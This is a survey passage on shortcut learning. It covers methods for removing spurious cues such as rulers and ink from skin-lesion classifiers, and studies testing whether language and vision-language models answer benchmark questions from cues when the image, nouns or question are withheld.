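With both collections, segmentation lowered the score a little on images from the same source and raised it on images from elsewhere. We would expect this if the whole photographs contained cues that worked only within their own collection. The gain was large only for HAM10000. It came mainly from the images from one Portuguese hospital, on which balanced accuracy rose from 63.2% to 84.4%.

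Most of the Portuguese images have black corners. When the researchers cropped the corners off, the networks trained on whole HAM10000 images reached 79.6%, so cropping gave about three quarters of the benefit of segmentation. Specificity rose from 30.9% to 65.8%, while sensitivity hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the networks had linked black corners with melanoma, but they acknowledge that cropping also changes the resolution and may distort the image.

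Segmentation also lowered balanced accuracy on images from two German hospitals, by 4.6 percentage points for the HAM10000 networks and 5.9 for the ISIC networks, perhaps because the program outlined those lesions badly. On the Portuguese images, the balanced accuracy of the ISIC networks fell from 86.4% to 76.1% when the researchers replaced the program's outlines with a dermatologist's. These networks had trained only on the program's outlines and seem to have become dependent on how it draws them. Segmentation also leaves in any hair or ruler that lies across the lesion.

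### Balancing the groups

Developers can also leave the photographs as they are and break the link between rulers and cancer by changing the mix. In the 1,000-lesion example, the smallest group is the 70 benign lesions with a ruler. The developers could keep 70 images from each of the four groups and discard the other 720. Or they could keep everything and give each image in group $g$ the weight

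$$w_g = \frac{n}{4\,n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $n$ is the total. A benign lesion with a ruler then counts 3.57 times and a benign lesion without one 0.40 times. Either way, rulers now go with half of the malignant lesions and half of the benign ones, so a ruler no longer changes the odds of cancer. Both versions need a cue label for every image that the developers use.

As a side effect, balancing makes half of the lesions count as malignant instead of 30%. This multiplies the odds of cancer by 7/3, so a lesion with a true risk of 10% would score about 21%. The developers can correct the scores afterwards, or equalise only the ruler rates and leave the share of cancers alone. A harder problem is that weighting examples more heavily adds no new ones. A network with enough parameters can memorise the 70 benign lesions with a ruler and still use the ruler for all other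 lesions.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it in 2020, changes the goal of training. Instead of the average penalty over all images, it minimises the average penalty in whichever group has the highest one:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

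Both classifiers in the earlier example have 81% overall accuracy, but Group DRO ranks the one that ignores rulers higher because the ruler-only rule gets every lesion in its worst group wrong. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to a group while its penalty is high. This is more stable than switching to the worst group at every step.

Sagawa and colleagues also introduced Waterbirds, now a standard test for such methods. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network that relies on the background fails on the few waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that Group DRO is known to raise worst-group accuracy considerably on Waterbirds,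 on hair colour in celebrity photographs and on a language task.

The method needs a cue label for every training and validation image. It can also fail if the network memorises the smallest group's training images, because the penalty for that group is then low. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early and penalised large weights. A network also usually does worse on new images from a small group than on that group's training images. To account for this, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's penalty, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. In the 1,000-lesion example, this addition is three times as large for the 70 benign lesions with a ruler as for the 630 without one.

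Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no cue labels for the training itself. The developers train one network, then train a second with extra copies of the images the first got wrong. If the first network relies only on rulers, its mistakes are the 190 exceptions in the 1,000-lesion example. Counting each exception about 3.7 times would make rulers equally common among malignant and benign lesions, at 29%. Counting each one ten times would put rulers in 13% of the malignant images and 53% of the benign ones, and the second network could learn that a ruler means a harmless lesion.

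To choose the right number, developers need some images with known groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that JTT relies on group labels for this tuning, although researchers often describe it as needing none. JTT also needs a first network weak enough to misclassify the exceptions. If that network memorises them, JTT has no misclassified images to copy.

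Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), assumes that an ordinary network has already learned what the lesion looks like but gives the ruler too much weight. The developers train the network as usual, assemble a smaller set with equal numbers of images from every group, and retrain only the last layer on it. Only this balanced set needs cue labels. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, DFR gave results similar to Group DRO with a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data. They recommend building the balanced set from images that the network has not trained on. But retraining the last layer cannot help if the network never learned the true feature, as in the XOR theorem.

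Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, replaces cue labels with environments, such as clinics. It looks for features $\Phi$ on which one and the same last layer $w$ is the best choice in every environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the average penalty in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ is the network made of the features and the last layer. Suppose one clinic puts rulers next to 60% of malignant and 10% of benign lesions, and another puts them next to 30% of both. At the first clinic, the best last layer multiplies the odds of malignancy by 6 when a ruler is present, and at the second it gives the ruler no weight. No single last layer is best for both clinics while the features include the ruler, so IRM favors features that leave it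 out. If both clinics use rulers in the same way, the shortcut meets the condition and remains in the model.

### Unlearning a labelled cue

Adversarial unlearning tries to delete the ruler from the network's internal features. The network has a shared part $f$, which turns the photograph into features, and two outputs, $g$ for the diagnosis and $h$ for the cue. Training is a contest:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \max_h\ \big[L_{\text{diagnosis}}(f, g) - \mu\, L_{\text{cue}}(f, h)\big]$$

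The cue output $h$ learns to tell from the features whether the photograph shows a ruler. The shared part learns to make this as hard as possible while keeping the diagnosis accurate, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two aims. In code, a "gradient reversal layer" does this by flipping the sign of the correction that $h$ sends back to $f$. A method called Learning Not to Learn uses this layer and adds a term that rewards uncertainty about the cue. Another, Turning a Blind Eye, uses a "confusion loss". If $p$ is the probability that $h$ gives to a ruler, this loss is

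$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when $p$ is 0.5, and rises to 2.31 when $p$ is 0.99. All these methods need a cue label for each training image.

The training would be harmful if it removed all information about rulers from the features. In the 1,000-lesion example, 60% of malignant lesions have a ruler, compared with 10% of benign ones. Features that give the diagnosis therefore always give some information about the ruler, so the two aims of the training conflict.

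Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested these methods on rulers and ink in 2022. They combined 35,574 ISIC images and marked the rulers entirely by hand, because a colour-based search program did badly, probably confusing rulers with hairs. They could not get the Heidelberg team's network or training data, so they created a similar fault on purpose. For the ruler experiment, they removed benign images that had rulers and added up to 18 altered copies of each malignant image that had a ruler. They did the same for ink, with the number of copies set to 20.

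The test images were the Heidelberg photographs with and without ink, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei digitally pasted rulers onto the unmarked ones. They trained every network six times with different random seeds. The average AUCs were as follows:

| Training method | Ruler experiment: plain | With rulers | Ink experiment: plain | With ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
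| Learning Not to Learn | 0.997 | 0.874 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.949 |

The hybrid, which combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal, recovered about three quarters of the performance that the ordinary network lost when rulers were present. Of the 2,461 pairs of a melanoma and a harmless lesion, the ordinary network put about 416 in the wrong order with rulers present, and the hybrid about 103. Without rulers, both got two or three pairs wrong, so the conflict between the two aims did no visible harm. At a threshold of 0.5, rulers cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 96.1% to 68.2%, and the hybrid's from 96.3% to 89.9%.

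These results are good, but the researchers introduced the fault themselves and labelled it by hand. The comparison includes only networks trained on skewed data, so it doesn't show how much a ruler affects a network trained on the original photographs. The best method also differed between the two cues. Turning a Blind Eye was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on inked images at the usual threshold (83.6% against 85.3%), although its AUC was higher.

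Bissoto, Valle and Avila had been more pessimistic in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast* (2020). They tried to remove seven artefacts at once, using a separate cue output for each, and judged that the Learning Not to Learn method was not ready for the task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the earlier team never tested the seven outputs separately, so some may have interfered with the others. They also point out that the method somewhat improved results on images very different from the training data.

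Their further experiments support both the objection and the pessimism. Working with the original, unskewed photographs, they tried to stop networks from relying on which instrument took each image, using image size as a stand-in for the instrument. For their main type of network, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC on four of five outside test sets, in one case from 0.768 to 0.857, while Learning Not to Learn lowered it on four of the five.

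They then combined two cue outputs. On one of these test sets, the AUC was 0.819 with ordinary training, 0.776 with the instrument unlearned, 0.758 with ink unlearned, and 0.573 with both unlearned at once. Other combinations did much better than that one, but unlearning the instrument alone was the best choice overall. A developer dealing with rulers, ink, patches and several cameras therefore cannot just add one output for each.

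### When one cue goes and another stays

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to remove a network's reliance on the coloured patches in ISIC images by correcting its explanations. Their method splits the network's raw score into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen region and a remainder. Training then adds a penalty whenever the region's part differs from what the developer wants:

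$$\text{total penalty} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum \big|\beta_{\text{region}} - \text{target}\big|$$

For a patch, the target importance is zero. The developer has to mark where the patch is, not just record that the image contains one. Rieger and colleagues used a program that looked for areas whose colour was unlike skin, which works for bright patches but would be less useful for a grey ruler.

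On test images without patches, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. A much simpler remedy, removing every image with a patch from the training data, gave 0.88. An older method that penalises the gradients used in the simplest saliency maps lowered the AUC to 0.75, though Rieger and colleagues had too little computer memory to tune it fully. None of the malignant images had a patch, so these figures do not cover the most dangerous case, in which the network misses a cancer because there is a patch next to it.

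The same networks could also use rulers as a cue. In a quick count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other measure in about 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. At those rates, a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.6. Heat maps highlighted the rulers both for the ordinary network and for the one that had learned to ignore patches, so Rieger and colleagues concluded that both networks used them. Heat maps alone are weak evidence for this, but the penalty applied only to the patches, so there was no reason to expect it to remove a reliance on rulers.

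Suppressing one cue might even strengthen another, the reverse of gradient starvation. If a network can no longer use a patch, and its confidence that an image is benign falls from 95% to 70%, the image's push towards the right answer rises from 0.05 to 0.3. That push strengthens any other feature that helps classify the image, including the absence of a ruler. This would also explain Brandon Hill's remark that a network prevented from learning one cue learns another instead. Rieger and colleagues did not measure whether their network relied more on rulers after the correction.

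Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related result about groups. For example, developers might have three equally large groups of benign lesions, one with rulers, one with ink and one with neither. They know about the rulers but not the ink, and can choose between two classifiers.

| Benign lesions | Errors of classifier A | Errors of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ruler nor ink | 5% | 15% |
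| Ruler | 25% | 15% |
| Ink | 10% | 30% |

Ordinary training selects A, which has the lower average error. Group DRO, if given only the first two groups, selects B, because B lowers the worst error in those groups from 25% to 15%. But errors on lesions with ink triple. The theorem applies to any division into at least two groups. For at least one group, but not necessarily all, leaving it out means that either the ordinary classifier was already as good as any when judged on the remaining groups, or a classifier that is best on that measure does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary one.

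Hiding a feature from the network may not help either. Rieger and colleagues trained small networks to predict which defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of the Black defendants and 22% of the White ones. Without race as an input, the figures were 44% and 23%. Most of the gap remained because other facts in the records, such as age, also differ between the two groups. When the researchers trained the network to give more weight to race and its connections with other features, the figures fell to 39% and 20%.

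Developers can also introduce new cues by accident when they select images. Delzer and Bender chose photographs of celebrities so that gender and hair colour were related in a fixed way, and background colour seems to have become linked to hair colour as well. In their selection of tissue images, a black bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue. Both accidents are more likely in small collections, so discarding images to balance one cue increases the risk of introducing another.

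### Do elaborate methods beat simple ones?

Leaving out the images with patches did almost as well as penalising explanations, and networks trained on whole ISIC photographs did about as well overall as those trained on segmented ones. Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmarks with mixed results. In some, ordinary training matched or beat the leading methods.

How well a method works can depend on how much the developers know about the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues compared many methods without giving them any group labels. On records of patients with acute heart disease, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. IRM reached only 89.9%, and JTT also did substantially worse than ordinary training. The groups were combinations of age and gender, some rare, so this tests reliability across patients more than reliance on a planted cue. The researchers' own method, which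 corrects the network only along the internal directions where its errors concentrate, beat ordinary training by 0.9 percentage points on these records and by 6.1 on records from intensive care.

Delzer and Bender's study of April 2026 tested five remedies with very little data. They used five collections of images:

- artificial squares, where the brightness of the background was the cue
- smiling and unsmiling celebrities, with a faint or bold watermark
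- blond and other celebrities, with gender as the cue
- tissue from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour
- ovarian follicles, whose size goes with their stage of development

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each collection except the last. In one version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the images. In the other, the cue was evenly split in one class and very lopsided in the other. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had only 8 training images and 2 validation images. They trained one network on each version and then applied every remedy to that same network.

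Two of the remedies were Group DRO and DFR. The other three use explanations of the network. P-ClArC looks for the direction $v$ in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue, much as TCAV does, and removes it:

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average for images without the cue. If $v$ is accurate, the later layers then receive the same cue information for every image. RR-ClArC keeps the activations but adds the penalty $(\nabla h(a) \cdot v)^2$ during further training, so that a small change in the cue has less effect on the score $h(a)$. These four methods need cue labels.

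Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) instead needs a judge, ideally a human expert. A program changes each image until the network changes its answer, and the judge then decides whether the changed image belongs to the new class. If only the watermark has changed, the image keeps its old label and goes into the training data as another example where the shortcut fails.

The table gives plain averages over the nine versions. Methods that need cue labels received correct ones. Average group accuracy counts each of the four groups equally.

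| Remedy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions and came second on two. On the remaining version, of the tissue images, it brought no improvement and DFR did best. Even with CFKD, accuracy on the worst group was still far lower than on the other groups in most cases.

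The ranking calls for caution. Bender is one of the developers of CFKD. The experiments used a second network as the judge instead of a person. This network had trained on a version of the data without the spurious link, so CFKD benefited indirectly from information the other methods lacked. DFR had to reuse training images, against its inventors' advice. The original network usually classified all 32 of these correctly already, so retraining the last layer changed little. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO also started from a finished network, although developers normally use it from the beginning of training.

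Settings were hard to choose for every method that relied on the validation groups. With two images in the smallest group, a network that gets half of such images right has a one-in-four chance of getting a perfect score on that group. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were often misleading about which settings would do best on the large test sets.

They also tried to label the cues automatically by clustering heat maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis. This failed on four of the nine versions, and in one small group only 20% of the labels were correct. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than with no correction.

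The methods differed widely in the resources they required. DFR usually needed only a few passes through a tiny dataset, and P-ClArC took one or two minutes for each setting. Group DRO often took several hundred passes, though never more than two hours. RR-ClArC sometimes took over 200 passes, each up to twice as long as an ordinary one, and its results changed drastically with small changes in the settings. CFKD required the most resources, because it had to train an image generator and produce four altered versions of each training and validation image. For a collection of 1,000 images, a human judge would have to review 4,000 pictures.

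### Predictions on a continuous scale

Most of these methods assume a few classes and therefore a few groups. A network that estimates a person's age or the temperature outdoors has no such groups, because its answer can be any number. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to this case under the name "deep spurious regression". In one example, a network estimates how far a handwritten digit has been turned, and each background colour appears mostly with a certain range of angles. The errors grew gradually as the angle moved away from the usual range for that colour. In a corresponding task with separate classes, the network either coped with an unusual combination or failed on it almost completely.

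Their remedy is a form of balancing that borrows information from neighbours. First, they estimate how common each target value $y$ is among images with the same cue value $a$, smoothing over nearby targets. Then they divide the targets into bins and smooth the number of images in each bin across similar cue values:

$$\tilde n_{(b,a)} = \sum_{a'} K_{aa'}\, n_{(b,a')}$$

Here $n_{(b,a')}$ is the number of images in bin $b$ with cue value $a'$, and $K_{aa'}$ is larger for cue values that resemble $a$. One version of the method measures resemblance by the targets that go with each cue value, and the other measures it by the network's internal features. An image's weight in training falls as either of the two smoothed quantities rises.

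Suppose a webcam has taken only 2 pictures at around 25 °C, while a similar webcam has taken 40. If $K$ is 0.6 for the first camera and 0.4 for the second, the first camera's smoothed count is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40 = 17.2. Ordinary balancing would give the two pictures enormous weights. Smoothing prevents this by also counting the similar camera's pictures, which help the network learn what 25 °C looks like. The method still requires knowing which camera took each picture.

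Xu and colleagues report consistent gains in tasks that include estimating age from faces, with race as the cue, and temperature from 47 outdoor webcams, with the camera as the cue. They aim for equal accuracy across all combinations of cue and target. For the webcams, that aim makes sense if someone might move or add a camera. If every camera stays where it is, a camera's cold location is legitimate evidence about the temperature, and preventing the model from using it could make the estimates worse.

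## Do large language models answer from such cues?

In text, a spurious cue can be a single word. Researchers found many such cues in natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the hypothesis relates to the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true.

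Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two widely used collections, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). For each premise, they wrote one sentence that it implied, one that contradicted it and one that was neutral. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly, whereas always giving the most common label would get only about 35% right. The workers had fallen into habits, often making a contradiction by adding "no" or "never", a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a cause, and an implied sentence by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Such patterns, which come from how people wrote the items, are called annotation artefacts.

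Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models relied on the artefacts by dividing the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests reliance on artefacts but doesn't measure it exactly, because the easy items may be easier for other reasons.

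### Word overlap and the HANS test

Another cue is the overlap between the two sentences. A program could ignore their meaning and answer that a premise implies any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS, in which the rule is wrong for half of the examples. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

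BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the items right when word overlap led to the correct answer, but only 4% to 16% when it led to the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers got 76% right and did about equally well on both kinds of item, and three linguists averaged 97%, so the items were not unreasonably hard.

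McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. But some of this gain may have come from a new shortcut. When the added data left out examples in which a passive premise implies the hypothesis, BERT got all such examples wrong, although it had got them all right before the extra training. In most of the remaining passive examples, the premise did not imply the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to treat a passive premise as a sign that the hypothesis did not follow.

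Models like BERT still fail on such items. *UNMASK* reports that a small version of BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on HANS items where overlap is misleading. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models answered "implied" for 94.7% of HANS items. GPT-4 did much better in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), scoring 73.5% to 100% on six sets of HANS-type items, but it scored 54.3% on a set built around negation, compared with 85.6% on standard items. HANS has been public since 2019, so a newer model may have been trained on it, which makes a high score harder to interpret than BERT's low one.

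Overlap may still matter for larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, did best on the datasets with the most overlap between premise and hypothesis. This is weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

### How much of the score remains without the image?

Researchers now test large models in a similar way, by withholding the image, the question or the supporting passage. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions from six benchmarks without their images or videos. They report that the models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

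That figure includes what a model would get by guessing. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. A better measure subtracts the chance level $c$ from both scores:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{partial}} - c}{s_{\text{full}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{full}}$ is the score with the complete input and $s_{\text{partial}}$ is the score with part of it missing. Asadi and colleagues give enough numbers to calculate $R$ for three of the benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy without the images, accuracy with them, and $R$.

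| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9%, 65.5%; R = 52 | 49.2%, 65.9%; R = 64 | 37.9%, 77.8%; R = 31 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8%, 61.5%; R = 57 | 44.9%, 63.5%; R = 57 | 32.1%, 68.8%; R = 25 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9%, 76.0%; R = 45 | 49.6%, 68.0%; R = 57 | 44.6%, 81.0%; R = 35 |

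All nine scores without images are well above chance. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them, an exception to the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

*MedQA-MM* breaks the input down further, using 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Averaged over 13 model configurations, accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% with the image and answer options but no question, and 29.7% with the options alone. Guessing would score about 17% to 25% on three of the six benchmarks. Adding the image to the full text raised accuracy by only 8.6 points.

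Medical questions often describe the patient's history, so a doctor could answer some of them without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tried to rule this out with 175 questions that clinicians agreed needed the image and that had no clues in the text. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images. Without them, models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, except GPT-4o, which scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer. A very low score without the image can therefore be a sign of appropriate caution.

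A model's explanation of its answer does not show whether it used the image. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without supplying them, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares models' answers with and without the image, because a single answer given with the image does not show whether the model relied on the text.

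Swapping the image is more informative than removing it, because the model still gets a complete question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports both kinds of test. On 2,548 questions, a text-only model scored 55.3%, while three models that could use the X-rays scored 58.2%, 65.0% and 68.8%. Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 65.0%, changed its answer in about 26% of 1,150 cases when it got an unrelated X-ray, and in 48% when it got one for which the opposite answer was correct. The difference shows that it used the X-ray to some extent, but it kept its answer in about half of the cases where the opposite answer had become correct.

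### Cues, memory or sound inference?

A model can score highly with part of the input missing for at least three reasons. The remaining text may contain cues. The model may have seen the test item in training and memorised the answer. Or it may have inferred the answer from what was left, using knowledge that the test is meant to measure. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

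In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on inference items with all nouns removed, which turns "The doctor paid the actor" into "The paid the". The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a newer test. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), people were asked to write ANLI's hypotheses to fool the models of the time, which should leave fewer easy cues.

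If memorisation explained the difference, more of MNLI than of ANLI should appear in the models' training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text for an earlier version of OLMo, one of the model families. It contained 21% of the MNLI premises and 72% of the premises in the first part of ANLI. Answers to items whose premises appeared in this text were no more robust to the removal of nouns or to similar changes. However, the search covered only exact copies, and the training data of most of the other models are not public.

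A stronger test used 368 new items that the models could not have memorised. For most of them, the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two other language models wrote the hypotheses. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI, while others avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed from the items, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Cues in those small words can explain this pattern, but memorisation cannot. However, the two kinds of item also differed in other ways, such as length, and most items had been checked by only one volunteer.

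The experiment does not show that the models rely on these cues when given whole sentences. With nothing removed, they correctly answered 93% to 98% of the items that lack the known cues. A model may draw the correct inference when it can and use cues only when the words it needs are missing.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested models on BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with passages that contain the evidence. Without the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better on recent ones than always giving the more common answer (64.5% against 64.9%). The models had therefore probably learned many of the answers rather than relied on cues in the wording, so the test is a poor measure of how well they use the evidence.

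A model given only the answer options can also try to guess the missing question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All did better than chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test on which guessing would give about 25%. The researchers then read 180 explanations of three models' ARC answers. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it tried to work out what the question had been. When it did this, the guessed question matched the meaning of the real one in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong.

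Balepur and colleagues conclude that success with only part of the input isn't always a flaw. This is reasonable as a claim about the model's abilities, but a model that reconstructs a question from its options can get credit without being able to answer it starting from the question, which may be the ability the test was meant to measure. The models' written explanations are uncertain evidence of how they reached their answers, and the researchers could not rule out that the questions were in the training data.

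### Rewording, reordering and adding text

Rewording a question to remove a cue, while keeping the correct answer, directly tests whether models rely on that cue. In medical multiple-choice questions, the correct option is sometimes the longest or most specific. *MedQA-MM* used a language model to rewrite options in 306 such questions to reduce this difference. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unchanged wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the rewriting did more than make the questions harder in general. Some of the effect may have occurred because the rewritten options became more plausible, not just longer. Removing two other kinds of cue, such as "always" or "never" in wrong options, lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 4.8 points.

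Changing the order of the options tests whether a model prefers a position. If the evaluator puts the correct answer in each of four positions equally often, a model that always chooses A will score 25%. Models can also prefer a particular answer word, especially when the input is damaged. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items with the nouns removed. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this preference. Researchers who ignore such preferences can therefore mistake a bias in the answers for a loss of information.

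Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" tests whether a model can reject all the other options, but a model can also choose it after faulty reasoning. A miscalculation can easily lead to this, because the wrong result matches none of the listed numbers. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs with an error in the reasoning, the final choice or both. In about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty outputs on multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned incorrectly but correctly chose "something else".

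Adding irrelevant text is an older technique. McCoy and colleagues describe a test by Naik and colleagues that adds "and true is true" to a hypothesis, which reduces word overlap without changing the right answer. Gururangan and colleagues cite an experiment by Jia and Liang in which simple misleading sentences sharply lowered the scores of question-answering systems. Ordinary question text can distract current models too. In the *MedQA-MM* study, a language model judged that the question's text had contributed to 32 of 300 wrong answers, and a panel of three experts agreed with it in 92 of the 100 cases they reviewed.

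### Shortcuts from examples in the prompt

Users often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show the model what they want. These examples can create a new shortcut. If every example containing "not" has the answer "contradiction", the model may give that answer to the next item containing "not", even though its parameters haven't changed. Researchers could test this directly by keeping the final question the same and varying whether the cue matches the answer in the examples.

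Two related experiments give limited evidence about the effect of examples in a prompt. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, three randomly chosen examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the negation items from 54.3% to 49.7%, but raised it from 80% to 92% on one set of HANS-type items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave two models five examples with the nouns removed, to test whether they would adapt to such input. On MNLI items without nouns, the larger model kept 72% of its above-chance performance whether or not the examples had nouns, and the smaller kept 67% either way. BERT-like models had improved considerably after training on thousands of damaged sentences, so five examples in a prompt seem to have a much weaker effect. Neither experiment deliberately put a misleading cue in the examples, so they can't show how easily a model would pick one up.

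### Do larger and reasoning models rely less on cues?

Some comparisons suggest that newer models rely less on such cues. GPT-4 did far better than BERT on HANS-type items. In the tests without images, Gemini 3 Pro had a lower $R$ than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, because it scored higher with images and lower without them. It may have made better use of the images, but it may also have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.

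Reasoning before answering also seems to help more often when models see the full question than when they see only the answer options. Balepur and colleagues tested each model with and without step-by-step reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 comparisons with full questions, but in only 15 of 36 with the options alone. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit the options, the two counts would probably be closer.

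Other results show no such improvement. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 were trained on the same data, which makes them a cleaner comparison than most. Without nouns, the smaller version kept 68% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and the larger one 70%. Grok 4.7, the only model in that study that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap than the other models had. But on the new items, it too did better without nouns when the hypotheses imitated MNLI (50% against 42%).

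The timing of a model's reasoning may also matter. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance elsewhere only if the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. A model that reasons after seeing the options can compare and eliminate them, which it could not do if it had to diagnose a patient without being given five possible diagnoses.

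Even a relatively small model can exploit cues in a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading image models they compared it with, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the other models, it had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source. The result shows that the benchmark's text contains strong cues, but not how much the larger models used them.

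### What filtering does to a benchmark

Many benchmark builders now remove questions that models can answer without the full input. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without images. A filter based on today's models may miss cues that later models can use, and those models may also have trained on the published questions.

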